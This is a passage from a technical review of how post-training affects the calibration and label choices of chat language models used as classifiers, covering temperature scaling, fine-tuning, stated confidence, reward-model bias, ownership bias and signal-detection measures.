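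The starting models were already extremely overconfident, so the experiment doesn't show that RLVR caused the overconfidence. The paper calls these models "base", but they appear to be the released Qwen3 chat models. SFT on the labels corrected the overconfidence, and RLVR did not. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that RLVR would also damage a well-calibrated model, because it keeps raising the probability of labels that earn the reward, but they leave that test for later. They also used the test set to choose the best checkpoint of each model, which probably makes both methods look better than they are.

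Their explanation of why RLVR didn't help is more important for anyone using these models as classifiers. They sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting models, and the label token at the end had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, whether the label was right or wrong. RLVR can only reinforce responses that the model already produces, and hardly any of these had moderate confidence.

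They then replaced the model's reasoning for a question with reasoning from another question that had led to a different label. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The label token does little more than repeat the conclusion already reached in the reasoning.

The uncertainty is in which reasoning the model happens to write. For a message *x* and possible reasoning texts *r*, the probability of a label is

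$$p(\text{label}|x) = \sum_r p(r|x)\,p(\text{label}|x,r)$$

Suppose that for one customer message, the model's reasoning would lead to "complaint" in 70% of runs and "other" in 30%, and that the final token always has a probability of 0.99. The confidence in any single run is 99%, but the probability of "complaint" across runs is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. The firm could estimate this overall probability by running each message many times and counting the labels, but that would take many times as much computation.

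Even the share of samples that give the most common answer may be poorly calibrated. When Nakkiran and colleagues sampled worked solutions to school maths problems from base models, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy, so the models were underconfident. Chat models were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder competition problems.

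### How far exam questions resemble labelling

Most of these measurements come from multiple-choice exams, which resemble labelling tasks because the model chooses from a fixed list and answers with a single token. But the two differ in ways that affect calibration. The letter A has no fixed meaning in an exam and is right about a quarter of the time, whereas "complaint" means the same thing in every message and may be the right label for only 7% of them. A slight bias towards "complaint" skews results in the same direction across the whole dataset.

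Exam questions also usually have one agreed answer, but whether a sarcastic message counts as a complaint depends on the firm's definition, and two employees may disagree. A model that is well calibrated on factual questions can still be badly calibrated when it applies a definition given only in the prompt.

Some direct evidence from labelling suggests that overconfidence isn't limited to exams, but its size varies a lot between tasks. The seven tasks studied by He and colleagues included toxic comments and film reviews, and every chat model had a higher average ECE across the seven than its base model. In the work by Yaldiz and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3 models had ECEs between 0.155 and 0.243 on the two moderation datasets. The same 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.072 on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and 0.173 on the main moderation set, so a firm can't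 assume that a benchmark figure applies to its own messages.

Adding worked examples to the prompt improves calibration in base models. Without examples, the base models that He and colleagues tested often gave little probability to any of the answer letters because they tended to continue in some other way, so they looked underconfident. Five examples fixed this. The same examples barely changed the calibration of the chat models, which already answered with a letter and were overconfident in it.

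### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair that does work is to adjust the temperature *T*. The user takes a sample of texts *x<sub>i</sub>* with known labels *y<sub>i</sub>* and chooses the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy:

$$\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_i \log p_T(y_i|x_i)$$

This recalibration needs the probabilities of all the allowed labels but not the model's weights, so it can be done with any commercial model whose provider returns token probabilities. It does not change accuracy.

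A temperature corrects the overconfidence measured in one sample, and another kind of text may need a different correction. Suppose the firm's model gives a batch of labels a confidence of 0.95, but only 80% of them are right. A temperature of 2.1 lowers 0.95 to 0.80. If the firm then launches a new product, and the model labels messages about it with 0.95 confidence and is right 95% of the time, the old temperature still lowers 0.95 to 0.80, which is now 15 points too low.

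A fixed temperature, such as the 2.5 used by Kadavath et al., needs no labelled data from the user. He et al. tried the same value on Llama-2-Chat 70B and found it a strong option overall, though the best temperature differed greatly between tasks. Fitting a temperature to five labelled examples per task was less reliable, and on OpenBookQA it made calibration worse than with no adjustment. This isn't surprising, because five examples give only a very rough estimate of accuracy. Even with 500 labelled messages, an observed accuracy of 88% has a margin of error of about 3 points.

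The clearest test of a change of domain comes from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. They tested four chat models on a collection of exam questions, after fitting the temperature either to other questions from the collection or to Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. The ECEs were:

| Model | No scaling | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from exam questions |
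|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B (DPO) | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

All four models had an ECE below 0.06 when the temperature came from the right domain. A temperature from the wrong domain left two of them worse calibrated than no scaling. The last column comes from a separate test on the same collection, so small differences between columns mean little, but the gap for Llama is far too large to be explained by the change of test.

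Other methods fit a curve instead of a single number. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve from confidence to accuracy, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Both need only confidence scores and labelled examples. Yaldiz and colleagues fitted both to part of the moderation data for their three RLVR models. On the rest of that data, isotonic regression cut the ECEs from 0.107–0.122 to 0.041–0.049. Platt scaling helped less, and didn't help the largest model at all. On XSTest, the isotonic curve lowered the ECE of the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.135 to 0.016, but that of the 4-billion-parameter model only from 0.122 to 0.110. A user can't tell in advance whether a curve fitted on one dataset will help a lot or a little on another.

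A low ECE after recalibration can also be misleading. If a model gives nearly every label a confidence above 0.99 and is right 89% of the time, a recalibration curve may replace almost all of those scores with 0.89, which brings the ECE close to zero. But the firm accepts labels only at 0.90 or above, so it would then send almost every message to staff. Adjusting the scores cannot separate right labels from wrong ones if the model gave them all the same score.

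Label probabilities are usually more useful for recalibration when the model gives a label without reasoning first. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh reported in 2025 that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions are miscalibrated but still predict which answers are correct. With only two labels, rescaling the scores with a temperature keeps the messages in the same order of confidence, so moving the threshold on the raw scores can select exactly the same messages as recalibrating them.

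### More than one temperature

A single temperature suits a model that is equally overconfident everywhere. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, instead train a small additional component that predicts a temperature for each token from the model's internal features. They fit it on a standard SFT dataset, so the user needs access to those features but no labelled examples from the new task. They report that it improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Because they fitted it on general data, those benchmarks already test some change of domain, but a firm's own categories may differ more from that data.

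Jin and colleagues also use more than a single temperature, but they change the model as well. They give each vocabulary token its own temperature and offset, chosen to spread the model's probabilities more widely, and fine-tune the model at the same time. This requires the model's weights, training examples with answers, and a separate set of inputs, which can be unlabelled.

After training on Alpaca, all four models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on the exam questions. Llama's fell from 0.178 to 0.105, but its accuracy dropped by 2.4 points. Mistral's fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%, which is too large a loss to justify the better calibration in a classifier. Replacing Mistral's separate settings with one learned temperature gave an ECE of 0.314, so most of the gain came from having more than one setting. On familiar exam data, ordinary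 temperature scaling was still better for all four models and did not reduce accuracy.

### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

Someone with access to the weights can also repair calibration by training the model further on correct labels. Xiao and colleagues call their version calibration-aware fine-tuning, which in its simplest form is SFT on the correct answer letter. They found that adding a term that directly penalises calibration error made little difference in this case.

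Fine-tuning four models on 3,000 labelled questions from three benchmarks reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) from between 0.14 and 0.20 to between 0.02 and 0.07 on 2,000 other questions from the same benchmarks. Accuracy rose slightly. Temperature scaling with the same training questions left ECE between 0.06 and 0.11. The fine-tuned models also did about as well as before when an automatic judge compared their chat answers with those of other models, so fine-tuning didn't undo the preference training.

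Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose badly calibrated models, so those starting values are not typical of chat models. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B chat model because its calibration was decent in their tests.

On ARC-Challenge, another set of science exam questions, fine-tuning gave a much lower ECE than temperature scaling for OLMo 2 (0.023 against 0.116) and Mistral (0.042 against 0.099). The two methods were almost equal for Llama, and temperature scaling was slightly better for Vicuna. ARC-Challenge was a mild change of domain, since the training data already included school science questions.

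Later work by Jin and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote this study, casts doubt on the method's reliability. They applied calibration-aware fine-tuning to the same four models, and each had an ECE of about 0.24, even when the training and test questions came from the same collection. After training on Alpaca, the ECE was at least 0.17 on the exam questions.

The reason may be that the models in the 2026 experiments learned much more from the training questions, and perhaps overfitted them. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy by 5 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 4 points on familiar data in the 2025 experiments. The 2025 paper had warned that fine-tuning too far for accuracy would make calibration worse. A second version of its method, which also trained on the text of the questions, raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left an ECE of 0.09.

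So a user who fine-tunes a model needs a second set of labelled examples to check its calibration, and should stop training when calibration gets worse, even if accuracy is still improving. The SFT models of Yaldiz and colleagues show that the approach can work for real labelling with only 500 training examples, and that some of the benefit can carry over to a related dataset.

For models that reason first, the same researchers changed RLVR itself. Their method trains the label token towards full confidence when the response ends in the right label, and towards equal probabilities for all the labels when it ends in a wrong one. The rest of the response receives the usual RLVR training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered the ECE from 0.107 to 0.071 on the moderation data and from 0.135 to 0.064 on XSTest. Accuracy stayed about the same on the moderation data and improved slightly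 on XSTest. Most users can't apply the method because it requires the model's weights, labelled examples and a full reinforcement learning run.

### The base model as a reference

If the base model is well calibrated and the chat model isn't, the base model can show how far to lower the chat model's confidence. He and colleagues choose the temperature that brings the chat model's label probabilities as close as possible to those of the base model:

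$$\min_{T>0}\; \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot|x_i)\,\|\,p_{\text{chat},T}(\cdot|x_i)\big)$$

The method compares two full sets of probabilities for each text, and its formula doesn't use the correct labels. This comparison gives much more information than whether one answer was right, so the method worked with five examples per task. The base model's prompt used the same five as worked examples. On Llama-2-Chat 70B, this was the only method tested that improved calibration on every task, and it was the best on most of them.

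Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM Is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the same idea without labelled examples. They fit the temperature only on questions where the base and chat models choose the same answer. If the base model gives 0.6 to "other" and the chat model chooses "complaint", the base model's confidence is a poor guide to how often the chat model is right, and matching it would tend to make the chat model underconfident.

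When the domain changes, the user can refit the temperature on new texts without labelling many of them. The result is only as good as the base model's calibration on those texts, and the user needs access to the base model, which commercial providers rarely release. A firm that classifies its messages with a commercial model has to label a sample of them and fit a temperature or a curve to that sample.

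## Whether a chat model's stated confidence can be trusted

A firm can fit a temperature or a curve to label probabilities only if the provider returns them, and providers don't return them for many of their newest models. Without them, the firm has to rely on stated confidence, which is generated text like the rest of the answer. The sampling routine doesn't make a written "0.95" match the label's probability or how often labels given that score are right, so any match has to come from training.

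### What the commercial interfaces return

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes an option that returns the log probability of each output token and of up to 20 likely alternatives at each position. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave the option out unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. Those two models therefore return no label probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do allow it, so they can be used for labelling without reasoning.

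Even then, the firm should test its exact request. In January 2026, a developer who wanted confidences for classification labels reported in the OpenAI forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned an empty list whenever the request also fixed the output format.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the same kind of option for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. Developers on Google's forum have since reported losing it. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that a classifier stopped working when Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro began returning an error that the feature was unsupported. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported getting no probabilities from the two models named in the title on either of Google's developer services, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned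 them. These users' reports cover only one generation of models and don't establish whether Google removed the feature on purpose.

Anthropic's interface has no option to return token probabilities. Neither Anthropic's *Messages* reference nor *API Coverage*, an unofficial list of the interface's parameters, includes one. Anthropic also notes that some of its models reject requests that supply the beginning of the assistant's reply, so a firm using Anthropic's models can't always force the label to come first.

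The loss matters less for models that reason before they answer, because their label tokens can have a probability close to 1 even when the label is wrong, as in the Qwen3 models that Yaldiz and colleagues tested. A stated confidence also adds only a few tokens, so it takes far less compute than running the model repeatedly and counting how often it gives each label.

### The early favourable result

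Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared stated confidence with the models' own probabilities for ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The models answered questions from three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Most of these models returned no token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. For GPT-4, the ECEs were:

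| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated number, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated number, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

In the last row, GPT-4 wrote four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers scored the answer with the highest probability. They took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

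In the paper, stated confidence often cut ECE by about half, but this depended heavily on asking for several guesses. With four guesses, ECE fell by at least half in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. With one guess, it did so in only 3, all on TriviaQA, and in another 3 the stated number was worse than the sampled share. A pipeline that asks for one label and one number uses the weaker method. The firm could instead ask for a probability for each allowed label, which is similar to asking for several guesses, but the paper's questions were open, with no fixed list of answers, so the benefit may not carry over.

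"Better calibrated than the probabilities" can also still mean badly calibrated. GPT-4's best ECE from a stated number on TruthfulQA was nearly 0.2.

### Reward models and high confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, investigated the reward model as a possible cause of overconfidence. They began by asking two pairs of open-weight models, each pair containing a version from before and after preference training, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The models trained only with SFT gave a range of scores, while the PPO and DPO versions mostly gave scores near 10.

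They then took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models in which each pair has a preferred and a rejected answer. They made two copies of each answer, added a random confidence from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other, and recorded which copy got the higher reward. ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, scored the high-confidence copy higher for 2,884 preferred answers and the low-confidence copy higher for 89. That preference is reasonable for good answers, but ArmoRM also scored the high-confidence copy higher for 2,598 rejected answers and the low-confidence copy higher for only 374.

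A stated confidence score could outweigh the quality of the answer. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM ranked the preferred answer first in 92% of pairs. When the preferred answer had a low confidence score and the rejected answer a high one, it ranked the rejected answer first in 59%. A DPO model, whose probabilities imply a reward, showed a weaker bias. Given a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of the same answer, it ranked the high-confidence copy first about 60% of the time, for both preferred and rejected answers.

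Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on the four combinations of answer and confidence. With *c* for the preferred answer and *d* for the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(c,\text{high})-r(c,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(d,\text{low})-r(d,\text{high})\big)$$

which rewards high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence *s*, scores the bare answer to get a reward *r̂*, and compares that with a running average *r̄* of recent rewards:

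$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

If an answer scores one point below average, a stated confidence of 0.9 lowers its score by another 0.8 points, and a stated confidence of 0.1 raises it by 0.8.

These results are for Llama 3 8B answering CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, without reasoning. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

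| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.208 | 0.59 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.222 | 0.51 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.56 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.58 | 77.0% |

The comparison between the third and fourth rows is the best evidence for the proposed cause, because the two runs used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. The model trained with the ordinary reward model gave nearly every answer the top confidence. Training with the corrected reward model gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in all 24 comparisons, which covered two models, six datasets and two prompting styles.

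The evidence that ordinary PPO makes stated confidence worse is much weaker. The paper describes a general decline in calibration from SFT to PPO, but in its own results ECE rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13. It fell partly because accuracy usually improved, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence is already near the maximum. Training with a biased reward model can make a model overstate its confidence, but SFT models were already badly overconfident before any reward model was used. On school maths problems answered without working, the Llama SFT model was right 12% of the time and its ECE was 0.86, which implies an average stated confidence of about 98%.

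Neither correction rewards the model for stating the true chance of being right. In PPO-C, the reward changes linearly with *s*, so it is highest at *s* = 1 when the answer is likely to be above average and at *s* = 0 when it is likely to be below average. ECE improved because the corrections lowered scores that were far too high, but longer training might push scores to the extremes. A similar correction for DPO worked well on most datasets. For example, it cut the ECE of a Mistral model on CommonsenseQA from 0.177 to 0.051. Only people who train the model can use these methods.

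### Plain, strengthened and hedged wording

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied confidence expressed in words rather than numbers. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying how the replies began. Plain statements averaged 4.03, replies with a strengthener such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged replies such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. If these scores are on the usual logistic scale, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged wording corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that people would choose the plain reply.

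People's preferences were much milder than the reward model's. In the datasets used to train it, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They had no particular liking for confident wording, and slightly preferred plain texts to strengthened ones. The reward model seems to have exaggerated the raters' dislike of hedging, although the very short replies it scored may also have been unlike its training data.

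The same explanation might fit Leng and colleagues' results. Their test compared only high scores with low ones, so it can't distinguish a reward for "Confidence: 9" from a penalty for "Confidence: 2", which reads like a hedge. Either would teach a model to avoid low numbers.

### The ownership effect

The confidence a chat model states in an answer also depends on whether the answer appears in the user's turn or the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open-weight chat models MMLU questions, each with one of its four options as the answer. They put the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the token "true" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage, and a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". They later repeated the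 test on GPT-5.2, a commercial model.

The table gives the increase, in percentage points, when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

| Method | Confidence, six models | ECE, six models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 26.1 | 22.2 | 11.3 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias, and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, raising the model's confidence in the user's answers.

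The effect varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B and 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts for percentages also asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the position may not explain the whole effect. In the multiple-choice tests, three of the four options attributed to the models were wrong, including many that they would never have chosen. This is less of a problem in the tests without listed options. On school maths problems and an open-ended version of MMLU, the average effect was still between 7.5 and 19.6 points, depending on the method.

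The remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's. The firm would request a label, then start a new conversation in which the user's turn contains the message and the label and asks how likely the label is to be correct. This requires no access to the model's weights, but it requires a second request for every message.

The second request, for the model's confidence, should start a new conversation, because continuing the old one leaves the label in the assistant's turn. When Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for its confidence in a later turn of the same conversation, calibration was worse on all three datasets than when it gave one answer and its confidence together. On SciQ, the expected calibration error was 0.340 instead of 0.234. Neither paper compares asking in a new conversation with asking for the label and confidence in a single reply, so the firm would have to test on its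 own messages whether the second request is worth the cost.

### Why the 2023 and 2026 results differ

In the 2026 experiments, stated confidence looks far less well calibrated than label probabilities. Averaged over the six chat models, the expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU was 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.22 for label probabilities. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2023 result arises because the two papers scored different answers.

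Tian and colleagues scored only the model's favoured answer, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and states 90% confidence in the option it chooses, but would state 60% for each of the other three if asked. Its ECE is 0.10 for the chosen options alone. Over all four options, its ECE rises to 0.43, because three quarters of its ratings are now 60% for options that are right less than 7% of the time.

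The models' stated confidences in the four options should have added up to 100%, but when the answer was in the assistant's turn, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When the answer was in the user's turn, the average total was still between 135% and 243%. Label probabilities always add up to 100% because the calculation forces them to.

Scoring the chosen answer is more relevant for a pipeline that records one label and one confidence. Scoring every option matters more if the firm uses the model to check labels from another source, because a model that gives wrong labels 60% confidence will accept many of them.

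The models and tasks differed as well. The 2023 models were mostly large commercial ones, and the only open-weight model among them, Llama-2-70B-Chat, improved less consistently. The 2026 models were all open-weight except GPT-5.2, and some had only 4 billion parameters. The 2023 questions were open-ended, whereas MMLU questions are multiple-choice.

The GPT-5.2 test, one of the few recent measurements on a commercial model, shows that the ownership effect is not confined to open-weight models. However, its figures are differences between two ways of asking, so they don't give the model's calibration under either. There is little basis for assuming that the 2023 results for GPT-4 and Claude 2 still hold for their successors.

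### Calibration and ranking

A stated confidence can be useful even if its numbers are wrong, as long as right labels tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones. Suppose the firm's model uses only three values across the 10,000 messages:

| Stated confidence | Messages | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6,000 | 5,820 | 97% |
| 0.90 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 80% |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

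The model's stated confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, and labels with a stated confidence of 0.85 are correct no more than about half the time. But stated confidence is good at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.80. If the firm accepts only the labels marked 0.95, it gets 6,000 labels with 180 errors, an error rate of 3%.

Calibration can also improve without confidence scores getting better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO (0.046 compared with 0.173), but AUROC stayed at 0.58, so PPO-C's confidence scores were hardly more useful for finding errors. Similarly, asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one on SciQ cut its ECE from 0.201 to 0.056, but a measure of how accuracy changes as the user accepts less confident answers fell from 0.843 to 0.815.

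Phrases can also give some indication of which answers are more likely to be right. Across the nine chat models that Zhou and colleagues tested on MMLU, answers with a strengthener such as "I'm certain" were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers 32%. Readers would take "I'm certain" to mean more than 53%, but the order is correct. If the firm has labelled examples, it can replace each phrase with the accuracy measured for it. When Tian and colleagues did this for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, ECE was 0.082, compared with 0.241 when they used the probabilities that people attach to the phrases.

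Label probabilities may rank cases better than stated confidence, at least in small models. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85 for the label probabilities of five open-weight chat models on CommonsenseQA, although four of the five were poorly calibrated. On the same dataset, the stated confidences of Leng and colleagues' two ordinary PPO models had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.63. This comparison is only suggestive because the models differ. GPT-4's stated confidence, however, ranked its SciQ answers about as well as repeated sampling did.

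## How post-training changes which label a model chooses

Post-training can change the labels a model chooses, whereas a confidence threshold only determines which of those labels the firm accepts. A model may become better or worse at telling hateful comments from harmless ones, or it may flag more comments of both kinds. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of human judgement, measures these two changes separately.

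### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments, 100 of them hateful, and a chat model flags some of them. The hit rate *H* is the share of the hateful comments that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of the harmless comments that it flags. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.85) is 1.04 and *z*(0.15) is −1.04. The sensitivity, *d′*, is how well the model separates the two classes. The criterion, *c*, is how readily it flags a comment. A positive value means that it is reluctant to flag, and a negative value that it flags easily.

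| Model | Hateful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 2.1 | 0 | 85% |
| B | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 93% |
| C | 98 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 2.1 | −1.0 | 55% |
| D | 70 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 1.0 | 0 | 70% |

Models A, B and C are equally good at telling hateful comments from harmless ones. B has the highest accuracy because most comments are harmless and it rarely flags anything, but it misses half of the hateful ones. The forum could make A behave like B or C by moving the threshold on A's label probability, but no threshold would make D as good as the other three.

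The formulas assume that the model's scores for the two classes have the same spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this assumption for scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. It found unequal spreads in every model tested, with a larger difference in the instruction-tuned models than in the base model. The value of *d′* may therefore change somewhat from one threshold to another.

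A model's criterion also depends on the task. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), 18 of 21 models answered "yes" less often than they should have when asked whether to take an action. But a model's criterion on those questions had almost no correlation (−0.01) with its criterion on another benchmark, When2Call, so the forum has to measure the criterion on its own comments.

### The same models, better at one judgement and worse at another

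In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used this method to compare six open-weight base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 641 German texts (chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries). Both versions of each model got the same plain prompt, so a chat template can't explain the differences.

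Laubrock calculated *d′* from the AUROC of the log-odds between the two answers, which covers all thresholds. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a *d′* of zero. A negative *d′* means that the model tended to assign higher odds of being AI-written to the human texts than to the AI texts, a pattern that changing the criterion cannot produce.

For comparison, Laubrock trained probes, simple linear classifiers that predict the author from a model's internal activations. Their median *d′* was 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the texts contained easily found clues to the author, but the models mostly didn't use them in their answers. Many of their *d′* scores were near zero, and the post-trained Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.24.

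Post-training lowered *d′* by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and *d′* fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. Averaged over three prompt wordings, *d′* fell by 0.29, but it fell under all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations.

Laubrock then asked the models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Post-training usually helped on this task, often by a lot. The table compares these results with those for the textbook summaries. The highest possible *d′* on the test with negated statements was 4.54.

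| Model | Summaries, base | Summaries, post-trained | Negated statements, base | Negated statements, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 | −0.49 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 | −0.02 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.44 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.01 | 0.39 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

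Probes on the base models separated true from false negated statements perfectly in all six cases, so the information was there before post-training. The Apertus base model seems to have responded to whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not", which post-training corrected. Post-training made little difference to most models' judgements of ordinary factual statements, where the base models' answers were already nearly as good as the probes'.

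In OLMo 2 and Apertus, which have public checkpoints, both changes came during SFT. On the summaries, OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT and then changed little, to −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after RLVR. Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and stayed near zero. Preference training therefore explains little of Laubrock's main result. However, in another lineage, the conversational variant of OLMo 3, *d′* on the chat messages fell only at the DPO stage.

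To locate the change, Laubrock copied internal states from one checkpoint into another while both processed the same prompt. Halfway up the network, giving the Apertus SFT model the base model's states for the question and answer cue raised its *d′* on the summaries from −0.04 to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. Copying the states for the summary text did not raise it (*d′* = −0.11). By that depth, the two versions differed mainly in how they used the text to answer the question. Lower in the network, the text states carried part of the difference in Apertus and up to 82% of the improvement on negated statements in OLMo 2.

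The SFT data may explain why one judgement improved and the other got worse. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test this explanation more directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news texts labelled as written by a human or an AI. On the newspaper segments, *d′* was 2.18 with correct labels and −0.06 with random ones. On the chat messages, it was −0.58 with correct labels and −0.21 with random ones, because the features that mark AI news don't mark AI chat. A firm that fine-tunes a model on emails could likewise make it worse at labelling text messages.

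These *d′* values describe how the models' probabilities rank the texts. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model version and text type, the model gave more than 95% of the texts the same label, so a pipeline that recorded only labels would have shown little difference between texts. This also happened in a pilot with four commercial models. None of them labelled more than 16% of the AI chat messages as AI, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written those messages. The AUROC of Opus's stated confidence was still between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so a different threshold would have recovered many of the missed messages. For GPT-5.4-mini it was between 0.20 and 0.34, and no threshold would have helped.

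### When the prompt states how common a label is

A firm might tell the model that 20% of its messages are complaints. Such a statement should shift the criterion by a fixed amount. In log-odds, Bayes' rule is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{AI}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{human}\mid\text{text})} = \log\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{AI})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{human})} + \log\frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})}$$

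and only the last term depends on the stated share. Laubrock told the models that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The last term is −1.39 in the first case and 1.39 in the second, so the log-odds for every text should rise by 2.77. The six base models moved by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average. After post-training, five of them moved by 3.67 to 10.93. The exception was OLMo 3 Think, which still moved too little, by 1.21.

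When the stated share of AI texts changed, OLMo 2's log-odds for the label "AI" shifted by 1.00 before post-training and 5.39 after it. For example, a text that looks human might have a 20% probability of AI authorship when the stated share is 50%, which is log-odds of −1.39. If the stated share rises to 80%, it exactly offsets the evidence in the text, and the correct log-odds are −1.39 + 1.39 = 0, or a probability of 50%. If half of each measured shift occurs between 50% and 80%, the base model reaches −1.39 + 0.50 = −0.89, or 29%. The post-trained model reaches −1.39 + 2.70 = 1.31, or 79%, so it labels the text "AI" with some confidence.

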